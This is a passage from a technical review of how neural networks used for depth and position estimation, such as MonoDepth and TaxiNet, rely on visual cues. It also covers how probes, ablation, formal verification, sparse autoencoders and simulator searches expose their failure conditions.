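The ground-contact formula doesn't contain the object's true size, so a network that uses it could measure the distance to an unfamiliar object, as long as it finds the point where the object touches the road. But when van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into a road scene, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in place of both objects.

They looked for the missing feature by changing one property of the images at a time. Removing colour had little effect on MonoDepth's average error, which, as a fraction of the true distance, was 0.124 on the original images and 0.130 in greyscale. The error rose to 0.244 when they filled every object with the average colour of its class, which removed texture and internal contrast.

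The network also detected obstacles without a familiar shape or texture. The depth map showed a pasted triangle as an obstacle, whether it had a car's texture or was plain black, at a distance that matched the position of its lowest point in the image. A car also remained visible in the map when only its outline was left. Without the outline's bottom edge, only the car's sides appeared, as two thin objects.

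Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore varied the thickness and brightness of a shape's bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the mean distance error, measured against the estimate for a realistically filled shape, was below 10%. A white edge didn't work, although its contrast with the road was similar. When they added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, both appeared in the depth map, though the map showed the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

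The vertical position of a dark lower edge thus explains several results that otherwise seem unrelated. In the table, the object is 19.8 m from the camera, as in the earlier example, and the network applies the ground-contact formula with its original camera height and horizon.

| Scene | Expected output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object with a dark shadow | 19.8 m | fridge, dog and triangles in MonoDepth |
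| Unfamiliar object without a dark lower edge | flat road | fridge and dog in MonoDepth |
| Camera tilted up by 1° | 16.4 m, or more if the network partly corrects for the tilt | crops in all four networks |
| Camera raised to 2 m | 16.3 m | formula only |
| Object on a bank half a metre above the road | 28.4 m | formula only |

The last two rows are untested predictions. The evidence in the first two rows is weaker than that for the pasted cars because it covers one network and only a few objects. Van Dijk and de Croon do not establish why the networks learned this cue. They suggest that the cause may be too little variation in the training images, or a property of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights everywhere in the image but not at every scale.

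### Other networks use other cues

Apparent size matters more in some networks trained on the same driving scenes. Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, tested two detectors on similarly edited images. The detectors, M3D-RPN and CenterNet, output a 3D box for each car. Their distance estimates changed with both cues, but especially with size. This may be because detectors learn from boxes labelled with each car's true dimensions, which the size formula requires.

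This result is less clear than the one for depth networks, because the detectors also did worse when size and position changed consistently. Lian and colleagues scored them by average precision, a measure out of 100 that is higher when predicted boxes overlap the true ones. Pasting objects at consistent sizes and positions lowered M3D-RPN's score from 54.3 to 35.2 and CenterNet's from 49.9 to 36.2. Replacing every predicted value except distance with the true one raised the scores on these images only to 43.3 and 42.3, so distance was the main problem. Some of the drop may come from the pasting itself.

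Lian and colleagues then used consistent edits as training data. They pasted cars at random distances, with size and position matching the distance, and also rescaled, cropped and re-projected whole images while correcting the labels. This raised CenterNet's score on KITTI's test set from 19.4 to 23.4. On nuScenes, a dataset recorded with different cameras, the score of a detector trained only on KITTI rose from 10.2 to 19.4.

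The training images can matter more than the architecture. In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) rendered 23,800 images of black cylinders on a white background, so that relative size was the only cue. The DenseDepth network did well after training on indoor scenes but was among the worst after training on KITTI. The absolute scores are less informative than this comparison, because the researchers rescaled and shifted the outputs to fit the true distances before scoring them, which can hide large errors when an image contains only two objects.

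The same conflicts occur in much newer models. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models that take images and text which of two objects was closer to the camera. In the rendered scenes, the researchers chose each object's distance, apparent size and vertical position independently, so some objects hovered above the floor. When they tested either apparent size or vertical position, they kept the other nearly equal for both objects. They also selected photographs with similar conflicts and used a depth sensor to determine the correct answer.

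The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Rendered, cues agree | Rendered, size misleads | Rendered, height misleads | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, size misleads | Photographs, height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
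| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

A score far below 50% is more informative than one near it, because a model that couldn't judge distance at all would be right half the time. LLaVA-OneVision scored 7.4%, so it chose the lower object in almost every case. As Zou and Marttinen enlarged the farther object or moved it down, the models became steadily more likely to choose it.

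Vertical position had a larger effect than size in eight of the eleven models. It is also the more reliable cue in ordinary pictures. When two objects in the photographs were at clearly different heights, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of cases, and when their sizes clearly differed, the larger one was closer in 58.1%. Zou and Marttinen note that this doesn't prove the models learned the preference from such statistics.

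Neither a larger model nor extra training on spatial questions removed the problem. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B not to use the two cues made it slightly worse. The models only had to choose one of two objects, so these results measure how well they order distances, not how accurately they estimate them in metres.

### Cues in the features of pretrained models

Many position regressors now start from a large pretrained model, so it helps to know which cues its features contain. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 such models on six tasks, one for each cue. For each task, they trained a small network on each model's features and left the model itself unchanged.

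| Cue | Task |
|---|---|
| Elevation | find the horizon line |
| Light and shadow | decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Occlusion | decide whether another object partly hides this one |
| Perspective | find the point where parallel lines meet |
| Size | decide which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture gradient | decide which of two patches of a textured plane is closer |

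Depth Anything V2, a model trained to estimate depth, had the best average across the six tasks. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five, although neither was trained on depth labels, and CLIP was last. No model did well on all six tasks. On the texture task, models trained on several views of the same scene did better than DINOv2. Danier and colleagues suggest this is because those models had to match small surface details between views.

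Models that did well on these tasks also tended to estimate depth well, but this correlation doesn't show that they compute depth from the six cues. Danier and colleagues tested the connection by training DINOv2 further on the tasks, then measuring the share of pixels with an accurate depth estimate. The share was 87.8% with the original features, 87.1% with the new features, and 88.5% with both combined. The improvement is small, but adding random numbers instead of the new features didn't produce it.

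A high score on DepthCues means that a readout could use a cue, but only editing the image shows whether a particular position regressor's output depends on it. MonoDepth's depth map partly reflected changes in the horizon, yet shifting the image up or down still changed its estimated distances to cars. Zou and Marttinen found that the correct depth order could be read from inside a model that gave the wrong answer.

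### Equivariance error

An edit can also test whether the output changes by the right amount, without any conflict between cues. Let x be an image and x_t the same scene after the object has moved by t, with everything else unchanged. The equivariance error is

E(t) = ‖f(x_t) − f(x) − t‖

where f is the network. If an object moves 3 m to the right and the output changes by 2.4 m in the same direction, the error is 0.6 m. The ratio of the two changes, here 0.8, shows what kind of failure it is. A ratio of 1 is correct, and a network that always outputs the same position has a ratio of 0. MonoDepth's slopes of 0.60 and 0.71 for the horizon are ratios of this kind.

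Measuring equivariance error requires only the displacement, not the true position, so an engineer can do it on unlabelled images. But it can't reveal a constant offset. A network whose outputs are all 2 m too far to the right has an equivariance error of zero.

Moving an object sideways by 10 pixels in an edited photograph corresponds to moving it Z × 10/F metres in the scene, where Z is its distance from the camera in metres and F is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, that is 0.28 m at a distance of 20 m and 0.56 m at 40 m. Shifting the whole picture sideways imitates turning the camera. At the same focal length, a shift of 12.6 pixels should change the heading estimate of a network like TaxiNet by about 1° and leave the cross-track estimate almost unchanged.

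Convolutional networks can fail such tests even though a single convolutional layer responds to a shifted image with a shifted output. Most of these networks also discard some of the values between layers, for example by keeping every second one. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that the output then shifts exactly with the image only if the shift is a multiple of the total factor by which the network reduces resolution. In the classifier InceptionResNetV2, that factor is 45 in each direction, so only one in 2,025 possible shifts qualifies.

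The remedy in signal processing is to blur the values before discarding any, but newer networks often blurred less than older ones. Azulay and Weiss moved 200 photographs one pixel at a time and recorded whether the correct class stayed among the network's five most likely answers. For about 28% of the images, a single step changed this outcome. The deeper networks were more accurate on ordinary images but more sensitive to these shifts.

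Training can supply much of the translation invariance that a network's architecture lacks. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven networks to recognise small objects at the left edge of a black image and tested them with the same objects elsewhere. Without pretraining, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than chance, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets. All seven did better after pretraining on ImageNet, where the training procedure includes random crops that move the objects around.

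In some cases a much simpler dataset was enough to teach a network to recognise objects in new places, provided its objects appeared all over the image. Networks that had learned from complex objects could usually recognise simple ones in new places, but those that had learned from simple objects often failed with complex ones. Further training could also weaken the ability. One network learned to recognise objects everywhere in the image with at least 95% accuracy, but after more training with the same objects at a single place, its accuracy across the whole image fell to about 80%.

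These experiments used classifiers, whose output should stay the same when an object moves, so they are only indirect evidence about position regressors. They do suggest that if an engineer fine-tunes a pretrained network on images in which the runway is always in the same part of the picture, the network may lose some of its ability to handle other placements. Measuring the equivariance error before and after fine-tuning would show whether it has.

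### When the edit itself misleads

Edited images are often unfamiliar inputs themselves. A pasted car may have a hard outline or be lit from the wrong side. If the output changes, the cause could be one of these defects instead of the cue. Van Dijk and de Croon checked for this with a control set in which the pasted cars had the same defects but consistent cues. Most networks still estimated the cars' distance correctly. Azulay and Weiss had filled the empty borders of their shifted photographs with artificial pixels, so they repeated the test with different crops of the original pictures and found that the networks were still sensitive to small shifts.

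A control can't remove the conflict between cues that an edit creates. No training image showed a car three times too large for its place on the road, so the network may respond to such an image differently than to ordinary scenes. Small edits reduce this problem. Comparing the results with those from unedited images also helps. For example, MonoDepth's slope was 0.60 for natural camera movements, not far from its slope of 0.71 for artificial crops.

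The method also can't find a cue that nobody thought to edit. When van Dijk and de Croon moved a car, they moved its shadow with it, so their first experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two. They discovered that the dark edge mattered only because the network failed to detect the fridge and the dog. A network that reads an aircraft's position might use tyre marks or a row of lights that the experimenters left unedited.

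One check is to hide every cue on the list and move the object or camera again. If the output still follows the movement, the network is using a cue that isn't on the list. Another check is to use the suspected formula to predict the network's outputs on new images, including its errors. If the predictions are far off, the formula is wrong or incomplete. Close agreement supports the formula only for the kinds of image tested.

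## Looking inside the network for the features that carry position

Image edits test only the cues that someone thought to edit. An engineer who has the network's weights can also record its activations, the numbers each layer computes from an image, and search them for information about position. The simplest methods show that a layer contains the position, and stronger methods show that the output depends on a particular component. A few recent methods give proofs that hold for every image in a stated set, but so far only for small networks and small changes to the image.

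### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, an engineer keeps a trained network fixed and fits a small readout to the activations of one layer. If a(x) is the list of activations for image x, the probe's weights w and offset b minimise

Σ (w·a(xᵢ) + b − yᵢ)²

over a set of labelled images. If the probe is also accurate on other images, the position is linearly decodable from that layer. Ding's readouts from pretrained models were probes of this kind.

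A probe can decode information that has no effect on the output. Suppose one layer of the ball network contains two estimates of the distance, s from the size rule and c from the height rule. The next layer copies s to the output and does not use c. The two estimates are equal on every training image, so a probe that reads only c has zero error on those images. An engineer who took this probe as a description of the network would wrongly expect the network to place a 40 cm ball correctly.

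Real networks keep a lot of information that their task doesn't require. In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) rendered up to 100 million images of single objects at random positions, distances and orientations against random backgrounds. They trained convolutional networks on the same images to output different properties, such as position in the image, distance, rotation or object category.

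They then compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two networks represent the same images. Networks trained on spatial properties stayed similar to those trained on categories until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, two networks trained on different tasks were often at least as similar as two trained on the same task with different random seeds. Networks trained on rotation diverged the most.

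According to Xie and colleagues, a network learns to represent properties that vary in its training images even when it never has to output them. A probe on a middle layer of a position regressor may therefore recover the object's category or size, even though the output correctly depends on neither. The same probe is more informative on the last layers, but even there only an intervention can show what the output depends on.

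Two comparisons help interpret a probe's result. The first is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, because random filters also preserve much of the information in an image. The second is to fit the probe on part of the range of distances and test it on the rest. A probe fitted to balls between 2 m and 6 m away will work at 9 m only if the activations keep changing in the same direction as the ball moves away.

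### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a constant and recomputes the later layers. Activation patching instead uses the component's activation on another image. If either replacement changes the output, the output depends on that component.

Suppose the ball network now outputs the average of s and c, and the training distances average 6 m. The image shows a 20 cm ball at 4 m, so s and c are both 4. The table shows what happens when an engineer replaces c but not s.

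| Intervention | New value of c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 m |
| Ablation with zero | 0 | 2 m |
| Ablation with the training mean | 6 | 5 m |
| Patch from an image of the ball at 8 m | 8 | 6 m |

All three interventions show that the output depends on c, but the direction of the change depends on the replacement value. No training image produces a value of zero, so that choice is arbitrary, and the later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. The patch is easier to interpret. It moves the output by 2 m of the possible 4 m, so half of the effect of distance passes through c. Patching is a cue-conflict test done inside the network, so it doesn't need an edited picture.

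Ablation can miss a component when another can replace it. If the network output the larger of s and c, setting either to zero would leave the output at 4 m. Patching c from the 8 m image would raise the output to 8 m and reveal that it depends on c. But patching creates a combination, here s = 4 and c = 8, that may never occur in practice, so it has the same weakness as an edited image with conflicting cues.

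### Zero padding as a source of position

Interventions can also test a cue that comes from zero padding rather than the scene. At the border, a convolutional filter extends past the edge of the image, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros. The layer applies the same weights everywhere, so a blank image produces the same activation everywhere except near the border, where the zeros can change it.

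Take a row of eight pixels, all with the value 1, and a filter that adds each value to its two neighbours.

| Stage | Values from left to right |
|---|---|
| Image | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The row has no content, yet after three layers the values depend on the distance to the nearest border. This filter gives the same values at both ends of the row, but one that adds to each value only its left neighbour gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, which differs between left and right. The border signal travels one place inwards with each layer. When a network halves its resolution between layers, each later step covers twice as many of the original pixels, so in a deep network the signal can reach the centre of the image.

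Some networks need this signal more than others. If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a fully connected one, every place in the image has its own weights, and the network can get position from them. ResNet-50 instead averages each feature over the whole image before its last layer. Moving an object then changes the averages very little, unless earlier layers have encoded where the object is, which padding can enable them to do. Padding could also explain how the depth networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested could measure a car's vertical position in the image instead of its position relative to the horizon.

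A network that measures position from the border should fail in a predictable way when the image size changes. For example, a taxiing network trained on images 360 pixels wide might measure the distance from the left border to the centre line. If a new camera produces images 480 pixels wide at the same scale, with 60 extra pixels on each side, the centre line will be 60 pixels farther from the left border. If one pixel corresponds to 2 cm on the ground, the network's estimate will change by 1.2 m even though the aircraft hasn't moved.

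A network that measures from the right border would make the same error in the opposite direction, and one that uses both borders equally might make none. Averaging over the image causes a second error. If the added strips contribute nothing, the centre line's features have three quarters of their previous weight in the average.

An engineer can test for this dependence by replacing the zeros with mirrored copies of the pixels near the border. In the example, the blank row then gives 3 everywhere after the first layer, so the border signal disappears. If the network's outputs on ordinary images change a lot, they probably depended on the zeros, although the unfamiliar values at the edges could also cause the change. Removing the padding doesn't remove every border effect, because fewer filter positions then include the pixels near the edge.

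### Which pixels can change without moving the output

Ablation and patching test one replacement at a time. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs, can cover infinitely many changes at once. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use one to divide the pixels of an image x into a set A that stays fixed and a set B that may vary. For a chosen pixel change ε and output tolerance δ, their system proves that

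|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

for every image x′ that equals x on A and differs from it by at most ε at each pixel of B.

VeriX starts with both sets empty and takes the pixels one at a time. The verifier checks whether changing the new pixel and the pixels already in B could move the output by more than δ. If it proves they can't, the new pixel joins B. Otherwise the pixel joins A, along with any counterexample the verifier found. If every check finishes within the time limit, no pixel in the final set A can move to B.

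Wu and colleagues call the pixels in B irrelevant, which can be misleading. Suppose a network has four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and its output in metres is 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄. With ε = 0.05, the pixels can move the output by up to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 m respectively. If the tolerance δ is 0.2 m and VeriX takes the weakest pixels first, x₂, x₃ and x₄ can together move the output by the full 0.2 m, so they go in B and only x₁ is in A. If VeriX starts with x₁, that pixel can move the output by 0.2 m alone, so the other three are in A and the most influential pixel is called irrelevant.

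To avoid such results, Wu and colleagues first change each pixel separately and rank the pixels by how much the output changes, then start with the least sensitive. On images of handwritten digits, set A averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order. Neither order guarantees the smallest possible set.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to TaxiNet images, using a network with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. The network takes a greyscale image of 27 × 54 pixels and outputs only the cross-track error, with a mean absolute error of 0.824 m on the test set. In six example images, with pixel changes of up to 5%, set A contained parts of the centre line and the more remote line and, in some images, empty pavement in the bottom middle. They explain that the network has to respond to the absence of a line as well as its presence.

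For each of these images, the proof covers every change of up to 5% in the pixels of B while the pixels of A stay the same. A change in the weather would also alter the pixels in A, so the proof doesn't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the estimate would stay acceptable under modest changes such as different brightness. They also give no value in metres for δ on TaxiNet, so it isn't clear how much the output could move. Nor does the proof show that the original estimate is correct. If that estimate is off by 2 m, the proof only limits how far the estimates for the changed images can be from that wrong value.

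The pixel sets are more useful for choosing which images to edit. If set A includes empty pavement, it is worth testing the network with tyre marks or fresh paint there. But computing a set is practical only for small networks. With changes of 3%, the computation took about two minutes per image for an even smaller fully connected network and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional network.

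### Circuits with proofs

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces its behaviour on some task. Researchers usually look for circuits by ablation and check them on a sample of images. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. If f_C is the network with every component outside circuit C set to zero, they prove that

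|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ

for every image z that differs by at most ε per pixel from one of a few chosen images. To do this, they combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with all components and tries to remove them one by one. A component stays out only if the proof still succeeds without it.

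Their TaxiNet network has two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by fully connected layers, and outputs a single number. The components are the eight filters. Hadad and colleagues set δ to 0.92, the network's root-mean-square error, and searched for a circuit for each of 100 groups of three test images, using only images on which the network's error was below 0.2. For comparison, they ran the same search while checking only the three images themselves, then used the verifier to test whether those circuits also held for all nearby images.

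| Largest pixel change ε | Filters kept, sample check | Share of these circuits that held nearby | Filters kept, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.76 | 62.2% | 6.07 |
| 0.005 | 5.77 | 9.5% | 6.82 |
| 0.010 | 5.78 | 2.0% | 7.91 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is a little more than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. Nine in ten circuits that matched the network on three images failed to match it on some image within that range of them. This is a worst-case test, and ordinary camera noise may rarely produce the images on which they failed. At 0.010, the proof requires almost all eight filters, so the circuit is practically the whole network and explains very little.

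A second guarantee covers the choice of replacement values in ablation. The image stays fixed, while the filters outside the circuit can take any values that the full network produces for images near it. Among the TaxiNet circuits, 57.1% of those found using zeros as replacement values met this guarantee, as did 63.3% of those found using mean activations. The circuits found by proof were no larger, averaging 5.4 filters.

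Both guarantees compare a circuit with the network, not with the true position. They also apply only near the chosen images, where the network was already accurate. On a new runway, the circuit and the network could give different positions, or the same wrong one.

The eight filters also contain fewer than 200 of the network's roughly 117,000 weights. Nearly all the rest are in the first fully connected layer, which every circuit keeps. The circuits therefore don't explain how the network converts features at particular places in the image into a position.

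A network can also have several valid circuits. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The network's output equals its second input, which one component copies directly. Two other components also produce the right output together, but neither can do so alone. An engineer who found only this pair would have a correct circuit that fails if either component is removed, but would not know that a simpler circuit exists.

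The proofs took three to five minutes per TaxiNet circuit. The largest network in the experiments had 72 filters, and its circuits took about 50 minutes each. The industrial TaxiNet network described earlier has about 100 layers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a larger network often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give the general form:

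z = g(Wᵀa + b_e)

â = Dz + b_d

Here a is the list of activations, z is a longer list that contains the strength of each feature, and â is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that one feature adds. The matrices W and D and the offsets b_e and b_d come from training, which minimises

‖a − â‖² + λR(z)

over many images. The penalty R, often the sum of the entries of z, favours solutions in which most features are zero. In one common type, g is the ReLU function. Another type, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Hindupur and colleagues show that each type is suited to a particular arrangement of features, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer can reveal different ones.

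Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images, and the places in them, where it is strongest. This can mislead in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature in CLIP that was strongest on a patch of background but was caused by spilled pills shown elsewhere in the image. They traced features back to the patches that caused them, and found that adding these patches to a blank image restored a feature more effectively than adding the patches where it was strongest.

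Han and colleagues judged by eye that, in one late layer, about 14 of the first 100 features activated most strongly in a different place from the part of the image that caused the activation. A feature that is active on the floor below an object is therefore weak evidence that the floor is the cue.

### Why position is difficult for sparse autoencoders

A property such as the presence of a dog may correspond to one direction in activation space. Position has a continuous range of values, so as an object moves along a line, the activations follow a path, which may be curved. As the object moves over a floor, the activations cover a surface.

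Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove which sets of activations a single ReLU feature can separate from the rest. Such a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can be active on all of a set and on nothing outside it only if the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, doesn't touch the convex hull of the remaining activations.

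Suppose a ball can be at any whole number of metres from 2 to 10. If the activations for these distances lie on a straight line, no single ReLU feature can be active only at 5, 6 and 7 m, because those points lie between the others. If the activations lie on a circular arc, a single feature can do this, because a plane can separate those three points from the rest. On a curved path, an autoencoder can therefore have separate features for different parts of the range and no feature for distance as a whole.

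The following example shows what this would look like. Six features have centres m at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 m, and the strength of each feature falls to zero 2 m from its centre:

zⱼ(p) = max(0, 1 − |p − mⱼ| / 2)

Here p is the true position. Neighbouring bumps overlap, and the sum of mⱼzⱼ(p) over the six features gives the exact position anywhere between 0 and 10 m.

| True position | Active features | Position read from the sum | Sum without the 6 m feature |
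|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m (0.5), 6 m (0.5) | 5 m | 2 m |
| 5.5 m | 4 m (0.25), 6 m (0.75) | 5.5 m | 1 m |
| 9 m | 8 m (0.5), 10 m (0.5) | 9 m | 9 m |
| 11 m | 10 m (0.5) | 5 m | 5 m |

An engineer who looked at the images that activate the 6 m feature would probably call it "object at about 6 m". Ablating it causes a large error at 5.5 m and none at 9 m, so the result depends on the object distances in the test images. Beyond 10 m, the sum falls instead of rising. This resembles the fall towards the training mean in Schott and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has shown that the networks in those experiments contained features like these.

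*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how sparse autoencoders divide such curves and surfaces among their features. In the best case, a small fixed group of features describes the entire curve, and their strengths change smoothly along it. In the opposite case, each feature covers its own stretch. The paper uses "dilution" for a mixture of the two, in which many redundant features overlap.

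The first test used artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and line segments. The autoencoders described these shapes most compactly when about four features were active at a time. With fewer active features, a shape was split among unrelated ones, and with more, it was spread too thinly across them.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on a layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which represents quantities such as temperature and calendar years along curves. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. For years, some features were active for one year in every ten, and others responded to the decade.

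Neither experiment involved a vision network, so an engineer might not find the same problem in a position regressor. But it comes from the geometry of continuous quantities, so it may well occur there too. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that changing one feature at a time often works poorly because it moves the activations off the curve.

When the labels are unknown, features that belong together can be hard to recognise, because their directions in D aren't necessarily similar. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. For a position regressor, the labels are available, so an engineer can plot each feature's strength against the true position, then patch all the features with a peak in the relevant range as one group.

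### Images with matching activations

Probes and autoencoders describe what a layer contains. To find out what it has lost, an engineer can look for a different image with the same activations. The usual method starts from random pixels x′ and changes them in small steps to minimise

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖² / ‖a(x)‖²

where x is the original image. Later layers compute everything from these activations, so an exact match also gives the same output. Any difference between the two images is then something to which the network is invariant from that layer on.

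For a position regressor, some of these invariances are errors. Suppose a layer of the ball network keeps only the ball's width in pixels. A 20 cm ball at 5 m and a 40 cm ball at 10 m are both 40 pixels wide, so their activations match and the network gives the same output for both. The two true distances are 5 m apart. Whatever the output is, it must be wrong by at least 2.5 m for one of the balls. In general, if two scenes have the same output, then

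|f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − y′| ≥ |y − y′|

where y and y′ are the true positions. If the positions differ by more than twice the tolerance τ, at least one of the outputs is a failure. Matching the activations at one layer after another shows where the network loses the information. In this example, the position of the ball's lowest point would still distinguish the two scenes in an early layer.

Images optimised pixel by pixel may look like noise and have no true position, in which case the inequality doesn't apply. An engineer can avoid this by optimising the settings of a renderer, such as the ball's size and distance, so that every candidate is a real scene with a known position. Activations also rarely match exactly. The remaining difference should be small compared with that between two unrelated images, and the engineer should check that the outputs agree.

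### Has an internal analysis predicted a failure?

Researchers could make a convincing case by examining a position regressor, predicting its error in an unfamiliar kind of scene, and only then testing it there. None of the work described above on probes, pixel sets, circuits and sparse autoencoders does this. VeriX does compute images that no camera has recorded and on which the output moves by more than the tolerance. But those images differ from a familiar one by at most a few percent per pixel, and the verifier doesn't compare the output with a true position.

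The best example is Sattler and colleagues' prediction that a camera pose regressor trained along a line could place every camera on that line. The prediction specified the conditions for failure and the direction of the error, and their experiments on the escalator and in front of the facades confirmed it.

Even this case has limits. The researchers derived their prediction from the algebra of the last layer and the training positions, so they didn't have to discover an unknown feature. Inspecting the last layer alone also wouldn't have revealed PoseNet's failure.

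For a stronger test in the border example, an engineer who believes that the network measures from the left border would predict the error for several new image widths before measuring any of them. These predictions should be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that every wider image has the same average error.

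## Searching a simulator for failure conditions

An engineer with a flight or driving simulator can look for failures without first guessing which cue the network uses. A program runs the complete system in thousands of simulated scenes and records each result. The engineer then works out what the failing scenes have in common.

### From scene parameters to a failing region

The engineer first chooses a few parameters that a person can understand, such as the time of day and the aircraft's starting position, and gives each one a range. Searching over half a dozen scene parameters is manageable and produces only images that the simulator can render. A colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, by contrast, contains 216,000 numbers, and most settings of those numbers look like noise.

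The next step is to write the requirement as a formula that a program can evaluate after each run. If an aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, a suitable score is

ρ = 1.5 − max |p(t)|

where p(t) is the true cross-track error at time t and the maximum covers the whole run. A negative score means failure. The score also shows how close a successful run came to failing, so a search algorithm can move from scenes that score 0.4 towards scenes that score 0.1.

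Random sampling is the simplest search, and the share of runs that fail is a fair estimate of the failure rate. A Halton sampler spreads the scenes more evenly than random sampling does. Cross-entropy sampling repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the scenes with the worst scores. It finds failures in fewer runs, but the share of runs that fail is no longer a fair estimate of the failure rate.

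Finally, the engineer plots the scores against the parameters and looks for ranges in which most runs fail. A statement such as "runs fail when they start 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway" is more useful than a list of 1,800 failed runs because another person can test it.

### The VerifAI study of TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues applied this procedure to TaxiNet using VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, and the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a trained network without describing its training images, so they could not aim the search at known gaps in those images. They later trained their own version and repeated the experiments. The figures below come from those repeated experiments.

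They varied six parameters.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting distance from the centre line | up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting heading | up to 30° on either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of the scenes, otherwise 25% to 100% |

Each run lasted 30 simulated seconds. Because many runs started beyond Boeing's limit of 1.5 m from the centre line, the researchers required the aircraft to come within the limit in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end.

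The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway completely in 9.1%. These rates depend on the chosen ranges. An aircraft that normally starts on the centre line would probably fail less often.

Some causes of failure were easy to find from the plots. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway when a run started about 1,350 to 1,500 m down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the centre line and edge markings. Extreme starting angles and distances also caused failures.

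The effect of clouds was less obvious because it changed with the time of day. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, and at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. A plot of scores by cloud type alone would have averaged these opposite effects.

Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the image shortly after noon and is much fainter under clouds. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations, they simulated clear-sky scenes at many times of day, with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared when they removed the shadows.

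The researchers originally included parameters for the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped them because the mark had a negligible effect on the network.

### What retraining gained

Fremont and colleagues then generated new training sets of the same size as the original and trained a new network on each.

| Training scenes | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
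|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the ranges above | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the start of the runway and near the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied scenes rather than from focusing on failures. Training on random scenes also removed the network's dependence on clouds and time of day. Adding scenes near the intersection reduced errors there, but the aircraft still typically strayed by several metres, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse.

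The researchers also took the network trained on random scenes and continued its training with 20% more images. When the added images were more random scenes, the network met the requirement in 85% of runs. When they came from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures, it met the requirement in 82%, no better than before. When they showed only the intersection, the rate fell to 73%.

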